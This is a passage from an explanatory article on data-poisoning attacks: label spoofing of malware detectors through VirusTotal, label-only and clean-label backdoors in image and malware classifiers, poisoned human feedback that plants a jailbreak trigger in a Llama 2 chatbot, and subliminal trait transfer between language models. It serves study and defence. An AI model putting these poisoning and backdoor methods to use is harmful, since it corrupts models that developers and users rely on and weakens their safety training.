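The company would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because the detectors still worked almost as well on untampered files. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The average over the eight detectors was 97.43% before the attack and never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points. Six published defences did little to stop the attack, which still had an average success rate of 82.14% against the strongest of them. Most of these defences look for training examples that stand out, but the poisoned files are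 valid programs with ordinary features.

### From a simulated service to VirusTotal

The researchers did not test some of the steps that the attack would need to work against a real company. VirusTotal uses more than 70 engines, not 13, and its query limits ruled out an experiment of the same size, so the researchers submitted only 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered pieces of malware, along with the originals.

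The harmless programs rose from no detections to an average of 25.90, enough for a "malicious" label at most of the thresholds in common use. Average detections for the malware fell from 52.40 to 29.43. A file that 29 engines flag still counts as malicious at a threshold of four or ten, so most dataset builders would have labelled it correctly. The test supports the claim that an attacker could use VirusTotal to get a harmless program labelled as malicious, but it does not show that an attacker could get malware labelled as benign there. According to the preprint, alterations aimed at more engines might do so.

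The researchers also assumed that the victim would collect the poisoned files. Real companies may check where a file came from, remove near-duplicates or rescan files before using them. Removing near-duplicates could be especially effective, since the attack adds up to 100 versions of one program. Waiting could also help if the engines' vendors correct their verdicts in the meantime, and some builders wait 90 days before labelling in the hope that this happens. The preprint leaves these precautions to future work, so the success rates apply only to a company that takes none of them.

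### The same malware with correct labels

Altered malware can also strengthen a detector. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran malware from RawMal-TF through tools that modify programs until a detector classifies them as benign. They added some of the altered files to the training data of new classifiers and varied the share of these files, τ, that were wrongly labelled "benign". If altered files make up a share p of the training data, wrong labels make up τp of it. They then measured each classifier's evasion rate, the share of other altered malware that it classified as benign.

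On one of Košťál and Jureček's two collections, a classifier trained without altered files had an evasion rate of 26.1%. When they added altered malware files amounting to 0.5% of the training data and labelled them all benign, the rate rose to 92.8%, while the F1 score on the unaltered test set stayed at 0.9960. When all the labels were correct, the evasion rate generally fell below 26.1%, because the classifier had learned to recognise altered malware.

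Mislabelling a fifth of the altered files was enough to raise the evasion rate on this collection. The rate fell, apart from minor fluctuations, when the share of altered files with wrong labels (τ) was 0 or 0.1, but rose significantly at 0.2 and above, regardless of how many files were altered. The second collection, which was more varied, tolerated a somewhat larger share of wrong labels, and its classifier already had an evasion rate of 72.9% before any poisoning.

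The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% probably overstates the danger to a well-built detector. The first collection contained few malware families and many similar files, and a classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second collection. Košťál and Jureček also set the labels themselves, whereas in practice the wrong labels would fall on the files that fooled the engines. Those files might be more alike or more misleading than the ones in the experiment.

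Even so, the experiment suggests that if the engines still recognise most of the altered malware an attacker uploads, the attacker risks improving the detector of a company that trains on it. The malware submitted to VirusTotal for *Weaponizing Ground Truth* averaged more than 29 detections, so it could well have had this effect.

### How preference ratings train a chatbot

Human feedback offers a different way in, because raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt train the reward model. Let r(p, x) be the score that this model gives to answer x to prompt p. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the penalty

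−log [1 / (1 + exp(r(p, x_rejected) − r(p, x_chosen)))].

The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training reduces the penalty by raising the scores of answers like the chosen one and lowering the scores of answers like the rejected one. If a dishonest rater picks the worse answer, training therefore raises the scores of answers like it and lowers the scores of answers like the better one.

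The developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. At this stage the reward model, rather than people, labels the chatbot's new answers. Developers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A dishonest rater can influence the chatbot only through the reward model, because the rater never sees the new answers and so cannot mislabel them. The poisoned labels have to shift the reward model's scores enough to change the chatbot's behaviour.

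### Poisoned ratings

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied how a rater could plant a backdoor. The rater writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as better. The aim is a chatbot that obeys harmful requests from anyone who uses the word but refuses them from everyone else. They simulated the attack by altering a public collection of ratings from Anthropic, in which raters had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They trained Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

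The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model gave the safer answer a higher score in about 73% of test comparisons, with or without the trigger. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 comparisons, that figure fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present, so the model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. On prompts without the trigger, the figure was 74.5%, slightly higher than before.

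The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. In the standard set-up, the backdoor appeared only when the researchers poisoned about 5% of the ratings, which would be roughly 2,100 comparisons in this collection. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Poisoning 3% was enough if the researchers ran the final training stage twice or limited the attack to one topic, such as murder, but the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

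Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may resist small amounts of poison because it already has to cope with honest raters who disagree. They thought a poisoning rate of 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. But when a backdoor did succeed, RLHF made it more powerful. The backdoor carried over to new requests and topics, which it did not do when the researchers trained models on the same poisoned data without the reinforcement learning stage.

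Several of Rando and Tramèr's assumptions favoured the attacker. The same person wrote the prompt and rated the answers, nobody checked the ratings for sabotage, and the developers reused the raters' prompts when they trained the chatbot. A company can easily change the first of these by having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. But the researchers also had to use existing prompts and answers, which put the attacker at a disadvantage, because a real rater could write prompts designed for the model under attack. The 5% figure therefore describes one experiment with 2023 models and is not a safety margin for current chatbots.

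A reviewer can't find the poisoned examples by searching for harmful requests, because raters write such requests on purpose so that the chatbot can learn to refuse them. The reviewer would have to notice that the wrong answer was preferred in some examples, and that those examples share an odd word.

### Feedback from users

A paid rater would have to do a large share of the work, or recruit others, to supply 5% of the ratings. Feedback from a chatbot's users has no such limit, because an attacker could open many accounts. The attacker could also choose the prompts, not just the ratings. Rando and Tramèr warn that ratings may become harder to check if developers automatically train on feedback from chat services open to millions of untrusted people.

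How much this helps the attacker depends on what the developers do with the feedback. If they use it only to find conversations for their own staff to review, a false rating wastes some of the reviewers' time. If every rating goes straight into the reward model's training data, the user has the same power as the rater in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Similarly, when a customer complains about a blocked file, a security vendor can examine the file or accept the complaint as a "benign" label.

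### What has happened in deployed systems

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called VirusTotal poisoning. According to a copy of the record in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples of it through a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. According to the record in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples all had the same compile time, and someone had made them from one original file with a tool that rewrites code. Some of the variants did not run but were still classified as the same ransomware.

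An early version of the case, in a copy hosted by Hack Liberty, says that several antivirus vendors assigned these labels and describes the uploads as poisoning the models that identify this family. It credits McAfee researcher Christiaan Beek but lists its source as "None". These accounts document the strange uploads and the labels that followed, but they do not give any model's error rate before and after the uploads, or establish who made the variants and why.

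Researchers also upload altered malware. Košťál and Jureček obtained VirusTotal verdicts for their published collection of almost 78,000 altered files. Lan and colleagues marked their 160 uploads as research and had them deleted afterwards. A sudden increase in variants could come from an attacker, a research project or a criminal checking whether antivirus engines still detect a piece of malware. If a company trains its detector on the files, the effect is the same whoever uploaded them.

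The false tags in Google's image search are a clearer example of deliberate mislabelling in a public service, because the extremists' purpose was apparent. The evidence for the more sophisticated attacks comes from experiments. Lan and colleagues obtained misleading verdicts from the real VirusTotal, as did *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, but both trained the poisoned detectors themselves. Rando and Tramèr altered a copy of the ratings and did not poison a chatbot in public use.

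## Why do a few chosen wrong labels do more harm than many random ones?

The results of two experiments on wrong labels seem to contradict each other. Braun and colleagues deliberately flipped 40% of the labels in a test of phishing detectors, and CloudSec Weekly reports that the F1 score fell only from 97% to 92%, though false alarms increased. FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, needs far fewer wrong labels. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed 3% of the training labels and used a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The trained model then classified 99.8% of truck photographs with this pattern as deer.

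The researchers measured different things, which explains part of the difference. F1 is an overall score, and FLIP also does little damage to overall scores. It lowered clean accuracy only from 92.4% to 89.9%.

The drop in F1 could also mean well over twice as many mistakes. A detector that misses 3 of every 100 phishing attempts and raises 3 false alarms scores 97%, while one that misses 8 and raises 8 false alarms scores 92%.

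The other difference is how the researchers chose the labels. Jha and colleagues calculated which ones to change. CloudSec Weekly does not explain how Braun's group picked theirs, but the result is about what you would expect from random flips.

### Outvoting the neighbours

The effect of choosing which labels to corrupt is easy to calculate for a nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores all of its training examples and gives a new file the most common label among the examples most similar to it. Suppose it has 10,000 training examples and consults the nearest 25, and that all 25 neighbours of a new malicious file are also malicious.

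First, flip each training label at random with a probability of 40%, which makes about 4,000 labels wrong. On average 10 of the 25 neighbours now carry the label "benign", but the classifier still gives the right answer as long as no more than 12 do. The probability of that is

Σ_{j=0}^{12} C(25, j) × 0.4^j × 0.6^(25−j) ≈ 0.85,

where C(25, j) is the number of ways to pick j neighbours out of 25. The classifier is right about 85% of the time, even though two in five labels are wrong.

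Now suppose an attacker flips the labels of 13 of the 25 neighbours and no others. The vote is then 13 to 12 for "benign", so the classifier is certain to pass the file. The attacker has changed 0.13% of the labels, about one for every 300 that the random errors changed. Most other files have none of these 13 examples among their neighbours, so the classifier's overall accuracy hardly changes. If 13 labels were flipped at random instead, the chance that all of them belonged to the 25 neighbours would be about 3 in 10^36.

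Consulting more neighbours is a good defence against random errors and a poor one against the attacker.

| Neighbours consulted | Right answer with 40% random flips | Chosen flips that guarantee a wrong answer | Share of 10,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 68% | 3 | 0.03% |
| 25 | 85% | 13 | 0.13% |
| 101 | 98% | 51 | 0.51% |

Random errors partly cancel out, and they cancel more reliably in a larger vote. The attacker's errors all favour the same wrong answer, so the attacker can overcome a larger vote by flipping a few more labels.

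The example assumes that the file is surrounded by other malware. If only 15 of its 25 neighbours are malicious, three chosen flips are enough to make the classifier wrong, and random flips at a 40% rate leave it right only about 58% of the time. An attacker with several programs to choose from would pick one like this. Unlike random errors, chosen flips also require the attacker to know which examples are the neighbours and be able to change their labels.

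### How much error can learning tolerate?

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) showed that learning remains possible when labels flip at random, provided that each label flips independently with the same probability and that this probability is below one half.

To see why, take a model that is wrong about a share e of all files. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: when the model is wrong and the label is right, or when the model is right and the label is wrong. Its rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is therefore

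e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

At a noise rate of η = 0.4, a perfect model disagrees with 40% of the labels and a model with an error of 10% disagrees with 42%. Training that minimises disagreement therefore still favours the perfect model. But the noise has shrunk the gap from ten percentage points to two, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect reliably. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², so a noise rate of 40% requires 25 times as many examples as with clean labels, and 49% requires 2,500 times as many. At 50%, the labels carry no information.

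The phishing dataset may have had more labels than the models needed. CloudSec Weekly reports that Braun's models reached over 95% accuracy with only 12% of the dataset labelled, so random errors could have averaged out across the full set.

Angluin and Laird's result assumes that the learner knows an upper limit on the noise rate that is below one half, has enough examples, and is choosing from a limited set of rules that includes the right one. Even then, finding the best rule can take an impractical amount of computation. The most important assumption here is that every label has the same chance of being wrong. In security, even honest errors often violate it. For example, antivirus engines are more likely to flag harmless programs that use a code-protection tool. If the engines mislabel 60% of those programs, a model will learn the wrong answer for them, even if they are so rare that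 the error rate for the whole dataset is below 1%.

Kearns and Li considered the worst case in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, each training example has a probability β of coming from an adversary, who may supply any example with any label. The adversary knows the correct rule and how the learner works. If the learner must get its error below ε, they showed that no method can guarantee success unless

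β < ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 10%, the adversary's share must stay below about 9.1%, and for a target of 1%, below about 0.99%.

To see why the bound holds, suppose a company has collected 10,000 genuine files, of which 100 are copies of one obscure malicious program, labelled "malicious". An attacker adds 100 more copies labelled "benign". The company would have exactly the same data if the program were harmless and the attacker had added the "malicious" copies instead. No method can distinguish these two situations, so whichever label the model learns for the program, it will misclassify 1% of genuine files in one of them. In both, the attacker supplied 100 of the 10,100 examples, or 0.99%.

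Collecting more data helps with random noise, but it does not help here if the attacker's share stays the same, because the number of wrong copies grows along with the number of right ones. The company would need information from another source, such as an analyst's verdict on the program.

This limit applies to guarantees, and an adversary above it does not always win, since most datasets and attackers are far from the worst case. Kearns and Li's adversary can also invent examples, while some attackers can only flip labels. But in the same situation, flipping labels takes even fewer changes. The attacker can produce a tie by changing 50 of the 100 genuine labels, or 0.5% of the dataset, because each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one.

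### Searching for the worst labels

The attacker cannot set the model's parameters directly and has to choose labels that will make the company's own training produce the wrong parameters. Cinà and colleagues use this two-level structure, known as bilevel optimisation, as a common framework for poisoning attacks. Jha and colleagues write the version for a backdoor that changes only labels. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses labels y′ to

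maximise S(θ(y′)) + λA(θ(y′)),

where θ(y′) = argmin_θ Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y′_i).

The first line is the attacker's goal, where S is the trained model's attack success rate, A is its clean accuracy, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping clean accuracy high. The second line is ordinary training, where θ(y′) is the parameters the company gets by fitting its untouched examples x_i to the attacker's labels. In practice the attacker also limits how many labels they change, since every change takes effort and risks discovery.

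With random noise, only the second line remains. The company still trains on wrong labels, but nobody has chosen them to do the most damage. For any given number of flipped labels, the most harmful set must do at least as much damage as the average random set, and the gap can be very large.

Finding that set is hard, though. The number of ways to pick 1,500 images out of 50,000 has more than 2,900 digits, and checking even one selection properly means training a model, so attackers have to approximate.

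Approximate attacks have worked since the early research. In 2011 Biggio and others compared random and chosen label flips on support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest gap they can find. Goldblum and colleagues report that the chosen flips caused damage even against a training method meant to withstand wrong labels. They also cite a 2017 attack by Mengchen Zhao and others that worked on several kinds of linear model without access to the model under attack.

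### How FLIP chooses its labels

Training changes a model in many small steps. At each step, the training program shifts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of examples. This direction depends on the labels as well as the images. If two datasets shifted the same starting model's parameters identically at every step, they would produce identical models, however different the datasets looked to a person.

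FLIP exploits this. The attacker first trains a private model on backdoored data, in which truck photographs carry the trigger and the label "deer". The attacker then works out which label changes on the original photographs would do most to steer the victim's training along the same course, and flips those labels. The victim's training uses neither the private model nor any photograph with the trigger, and it does not have to match the private model's training exactly for the backdoor to form.

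Photographs without the trigger can teach a model to respond to it. A linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, gives some idea of how. Flipping a photograph's label adds some multiple of its features to the weights during training. Hundreds of well-chosen flips can together push the weights towards the trigger, even if no single photograph looks like it.

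A deep network computes internal features from the pixels, so pixel similarity is a poor guide to which labels to flip. When Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the photographs that most resembled the trigger, the attack worked about as well as when they flipped the labels of randomly chosen truck photographs. They also found that FLIP's labels at first moved the model in almost the same direction as clean labels would have. After about 200 batches, near the end of the first pass through the data, the direction switched abruptly to that of the openly backdoored training.

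The table gives their results for a ResNet-32 network, averaged over ten runs. The training set held 50,000 photographs. The clean accuracy shown is for the wave pattern, and it was similar for the other triggers.

| Labels changed | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success, wave pattern | Attack success, patches in four corners | Attack success, three altered pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
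| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The attack largely failed with the three-pixel trigger, so an attacker can't plant just any pattern this way.

The same paper has a better comparison with random errors than the phishing experiment, because the data and the model stay the same. Jha and colleagues labelled randomly chosen truck photographs "deer". This method needed roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP to plant the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell quickly. The errors were not fully random, since each one relabelled a truck as a deer. Errors spread over all ten classes would presumably have helped the attacker less.

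Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack to test label audits against it. With the wave pattern and 1,500 flips, they measured an attack success rate of 99.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. With a patch, they reached only 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. But that was a single run, and their patch covered nine pixels in one corner, while the original trigger had patches in all four corners.

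Of the 1,500 labels that FLIP changed, 1,297 belonged to trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of trucks, so about 26% of the trucks had a wrong label, compared with 3% of the whole training set. The changes were concentrated among trucks because those changes do the most to create a backdoor that makes a model classify trucks as deer, not because FLIP requires it.

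### What the attacker has to know

A poisoning rate of 3% counts only the labels that FLIP changes, and the attacker needs access to many more to choose them. A crowd worker who receives a random 3% of the photographs could choose only from those. Jha and colleagues, who have a group of colluding workers in mind, found that the attack weakened gradually when the attacker knew only a random part of the training images, and that it depended more on knowing the images than on knowing the network. It was also weaker against some other networks.

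An attacker who supplies labels through a model has much better access. When a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, the teacher labels every example. It can also give graded labels, such as "70% truck, 30% deer", instead of a single class.

Developers had some reason to think that training a student model on a teacher's labels was safe. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher with an ordinary backdoor, which responded to the trigger more than 99% of the time. A student trained on its labels for clean photographs responded to the trigger only 0.2% of the time, because the teacher behaved normally on photographs without the trigger and its labels therefore didn't teach the student the backdoor. But when the researchers used a version of FLIP to choose graded labels for their effect on training, the backdoor did reach the student.

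### How many flips change one prediction?

An attacker can change a single prediction without a backdoor, by flipping labels in the training data. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how few labels the attacker would have to flip. Their example is a loan applicant who corrupts the training data so that the bank's model approves the loan. The applicant knows that the bank uses a linear classifier but not how the bank trains it.

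One study defines a dataset's robustness, for one input and one desired answer, as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all of the labels and also gives that answer. For one handwritten "0", relabelling two training examples as "4" was enough. A rejected applicant could also use the smallest set of flips to check whether any of those labels are wrong and contest the decision.

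Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. They calculated upper and lower bounds instead. They found an upper bound by training a classifier that gave the desired answer and counting how many of the original labels it contradicted. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels.

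The high figures make the datasets look safer than they are. The count includes labels that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack, so part of a bound of 31% may reflect a poor fit. An attacker who knows more about the model may also need far fewer flips. On a film-review dataset with 6,920 training examples, Gupta's upper bound averaged 1,758 labels. An earlier method by Yang, Xu and Yu, which requires knowledge of the victim's model, needed only 67 on average. However, its flips produced the desired answer in 61% of cases, compared with 99% for Gupta's.

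The low figures also need caution because they show that a suitable classifier exists, but training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, between 17% and 100% of test inputs received the desired answer, depending on the dataset. The share was lowest for the handwritten digits, which also had the lowest bound. The two flips for the "0" are therefore much less certain to work than the 13 flips in the nearest-neighbour example.

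On a dataset of census records, adding random flips to the chosen ones until the total doubled or quadrupled sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy without making the attacker's desired answer any more likely. The extra errors also made the attack easier to notice.

### Testing a model with random flips

A company can reasonably test how well its detector handles accidental errors spread evenly over the data by flipping a random share of the labels, retraining the detector and measuring how far its score falls. If the score collapses when only 5% of the labels are flipped, analysts' typing mistakes should be a more immediate concern than attackers.

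A good result provides little evidence about poisoning, because each run tries one random set of flips, while an attacker searches for the most harmful set. In the nearest-neighbour example, the company could flip 13 random labels a billion times and would almost certainly never pick all 13 from the 25 neighbours. Even if it did, one extra mistake would not noticeably change the score.

The company can make the test more demanding by concentrating the errors in one malware family. It could flip a growing share of that family's labels and measure how often the detector misses the family, much as Košťál and Jureček did with altered malware.

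Running a known attack such as FLIP is even more demanding. A successful attack shows the company that its detector is vulnerable, but a failed one does not show that it is safe, because a different choice of labels might still succeed and the company cannot try them all. Even for a linear classifier and a single prediction, nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the smallest harmful set of wrong labels.

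## How can a correctly labelled example poison a model?

An attacker could poison a company's models even if its annotators labelled every example correctly. In the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, for example, every poisoned message was labelled as spam and really was spam.

A correctly labelled example can poison a model because the annotator and the model classify it using different information. A person labels a photograph "dog" because it looks like a dog. A neural network turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, its internal features, and its last layer picks a class from those numbers alone. Two photographs that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same internal features. Label spoofing exploits a similar gap between antivirus engines and detectors, but it usually needs the engines to attach a misleading label. In clean-label poisoning, the label is correct, and the damage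 comes from other inputs that the model learns to treat the same way.

### Feature collision

The name "clean-label" comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attacker wants a network to misclassify one particular photograph, the target t, and cannot alter that photograph. Say the target shows a fish and the attacker wants the answer "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b, and looks for a slightly different version of it:

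p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for image x, and the double bars measure distance. The first term is small when the new image's features are close to those of the fish. The second term is small when its pixels are close to those of the original dog, and β sets the weight of this term. The resulting image p still looks like a dog, so the annotator correctly labels it "dog", but its features are close to those of the fish.

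To see how this affects the fish, suppose the last layer gives each image a score s(x) = w·f(x) + c and answers "dog" when the score is positive. The scores of the fish and the poisoned dog can differ by at most

|s(t) − s(p)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖f(t) − f(p)‖.

Training pushes s(p) above zero because p is labelled "dog". If s(p) exceeds the right-hand side, the fish's score must be positive too. The fish is not in the training data, so no label corrects the mistake.

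Shafahi and colleagues tested this on transfer learning, in which a builder retrains only the last layer of an already trained network, often because they have few examples of their own. The researchers added one poisoned image to 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They repeated the experiment with 1,099 different target photographs, and the network misclassified every one, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other photographs fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. An earlier method by Koh and Liang succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

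The attack scored 100% partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so training could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. Their attacker also knew the network's parameters, which is realistic when builders start from a public network, but did not need to know the other training examples.

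### Training the whole network

The argument about scores assumes that f stays the same. If the builder retrains every layer, f changes, and training can separate the poisoned image's features from the target's. This happened when Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poisoned frog on a CIFAR-10 network, with an airplane as the target. The early layers changed until the poisoned frog's features were back among those of other frogs, and the network still classified the airplane correctly.

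They had more success with 50 poisoned images, each made from a different photograph. They also blended a faint copy of the target into each image to make it harder for the network to learn features that separated the poisoned images from the target. These images made up 0.1% of the training set, and the network classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen targets and on 70% of those the network had been least sure about before the poisoning.

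Shafahi and colleagues expected an unsuspecting labeller to correctly label a picture of a dog with a faint bird laid over it as a dog. But the overlay becomes noticeable at 50% opacity, and a labeller who saw all the poisoned images side by side might wonder why the same bird appeared in each. The network also started from parameters already trained on clean data, so these results do not apply to models trained from scratch.

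In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried feature collision on networks that started from random parameters, and it failed at every poisoning rate. Such a network has no settled features at the start for the attacker to aim at. Their own method, MetaPoison, addresses the same two-level problem as FLIP, but the attacker changes pixels instead of labels. The attacker looks for small changes to the images that will make the trained network give the wrong answer on the target. Calculating the effect of each change over a whole training run is impractical for a deep network, so MetaPoison calculates it only two training steps ahead and averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training.

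When 1% of the training images were poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of attempts on networks trained from scratch, depending on the network type and the two classes involved. Success fell most steeply between poisoning rates of 1% and 0.1%. On a network already trained on clean data, about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for the attack to succeed every time. In that experiment, the features of the poisoned images did not collide with those of the target, so a defender who searches only for collisions could miss them.

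The poisoned images can even belong to the same class as the target. Huang and colleagues altered photographs of birds, all correctly labelled "bird", so that the network would fail to recognise another bird. This worked in every trial, and the equivalent attack on airplanes worked in 95%, though both required poisoning 10% of the training data. The researchers suggest that people could use the method to hide from a face identification system by submitting altered photographs of themselves under their own names.

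### Harmless programs in a malware dataset

Malware authors can use a backdoor because they can change the file they want to disguise. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a threat intelligence platform. The platform's antivirus engines correctly label the programs "benign". The attacker later puts the same trigger in malware to get it past a detector trained on those programs.

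Suppose 800 of a company's 80,000 training files contain the trigger and all 800 are harmless. A detector that treats the trigger as a sign of harmless software then makes no mistakes on these files. An analyst who rechecked them would confirm every label. The detector has learned a pattern that exists in the data only because the attacker put it there.

EMBER, a public collection of labelled Windows files, has 600,000 for training. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of that training set. They then tested a detector built from decision trees, using malware it would normally have caught. When the malware contained the trigger, the detector caught less than 3% of it on average. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

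That attacker could give the chosen features any values found in harmless files, which may be impossible in a program that still has to run. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that they could reliably change in real Windows files. When they used only these, at the same poisoning rate, the detector caught 56% of triggered malware, up from less than 3%, and a neural network caught 41%. They also tested an attacker who had no access to the company's model, knew only a fifth of its training data and used a less conspicuous trigger. This attacker reduced detection by about 11 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1% and about 40 points at 4%.

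The attack also worked on files other than Windows ones. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a detector for malicious PDF files caught only 21% of those with the trigger, and with 2% poisoned, a detector for Android malware caught 43%.

The researchers also checked that the labels would stay correct. They tried to add the trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs for each of the two Windows detectors, and ran the altered files in a sandbox. Every harmless program they managed to alter kept its "benign" label, and two commercial antivirus engines also classified these programs as benign. But the researchers could not add the trigger to some programs, and only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still did what its author intended. An attacker who writes their own programs could probably avoid many of these problems.

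### Would the attacks work outside a laboratory?

A sceptic could object that these attacks work only if the attacker knows a great deal about the victim. Feature collision failed completely against networks trained from scratch. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker must know which features the detector uses, and security companies have no reason to publish theirs.

Huang and colleagues have some evidence against this objection. They uploaded poisoned copies of CIFAR-10 to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers without telling customers what kind of network it used or how it trained it. They had optimised the poisoned images for a different network. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, the trained classifiers misclassified the target in more than 15% of cases. Most attempts failed, but an attacker with several possible targets may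 need only one success. But the researchers supplied the entire dataset themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could get 250 altered images into someone else's collection.

How well correctly labelled examples poison a malware detector depends heavily on which harmless files the attacker alters. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of the attack on an older and a newer collection of Windows files, at a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the eight versions.

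| Training data | Harmless files chosen at random | Harmless files that resemble malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER 2018 | 6–78% | 43–99% |
| EMBER 2024 (64-bit programs) | 3–17% | 67–99% |

On the 2024 data, the attack almost stopped working with randomly chosen files, but testing only those files would understate its effectiveness. Utomo and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how close the files are to the detector's boundary between harmless and malicious. The detector already classifies a typical harmless program with confidence, so learning the trigger barely improves its prediction. It is less certain about a harmless program that resembles malware, so the trigger helps it get the label right.

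The high success rates do not yet show that these attacks are practical. Utomo and colleagues changed only lists of feature values, without building working programs, and tested one type of detector. Severi's group did build working programs, which made their attack much weaker. Published success rates can therefore overstate the threat, but a single failed attack is poor evidence that a detector is safe.

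### Subliminal learning

Chatbot developers often train one model on another's answers, where poison can be even harder to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student model starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, and the researchers train it on the remaining sequences. When they then ask the student about its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before training.

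An annotator who checked this data would find requests for numbers answered with numbers. They would see no wrong answers to correct or mentions of an animal to remove.

The original experiment worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model. It failed when they did not, for instance when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, point out. Cloud's group had a mathematical explanation for this, and a simplified version is short. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's parameters after it has been trained to have the trait. Let g(x) be the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the model's output for prompt x. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g(x)·Δ. A training step of size η towards the teacher's output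 changes the student's parameters by

η (g(x)·Δ) g(x).

The dot product of this step with Δ is η(g(x)·Δ)², which is never negative. So when the student learns to imitate the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, its parameters tend to move in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. A student with different starting parameters has different gradients, so the argument no longer holds. The calculation does not give the strength of the effect, and it assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, whereas the cat-loving teacher got its trait from an instruction.

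Later experiments have produced mixed results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In one test, a student chose wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out. The figure before training was 8.9%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex opinion, that AI is superior to humans.

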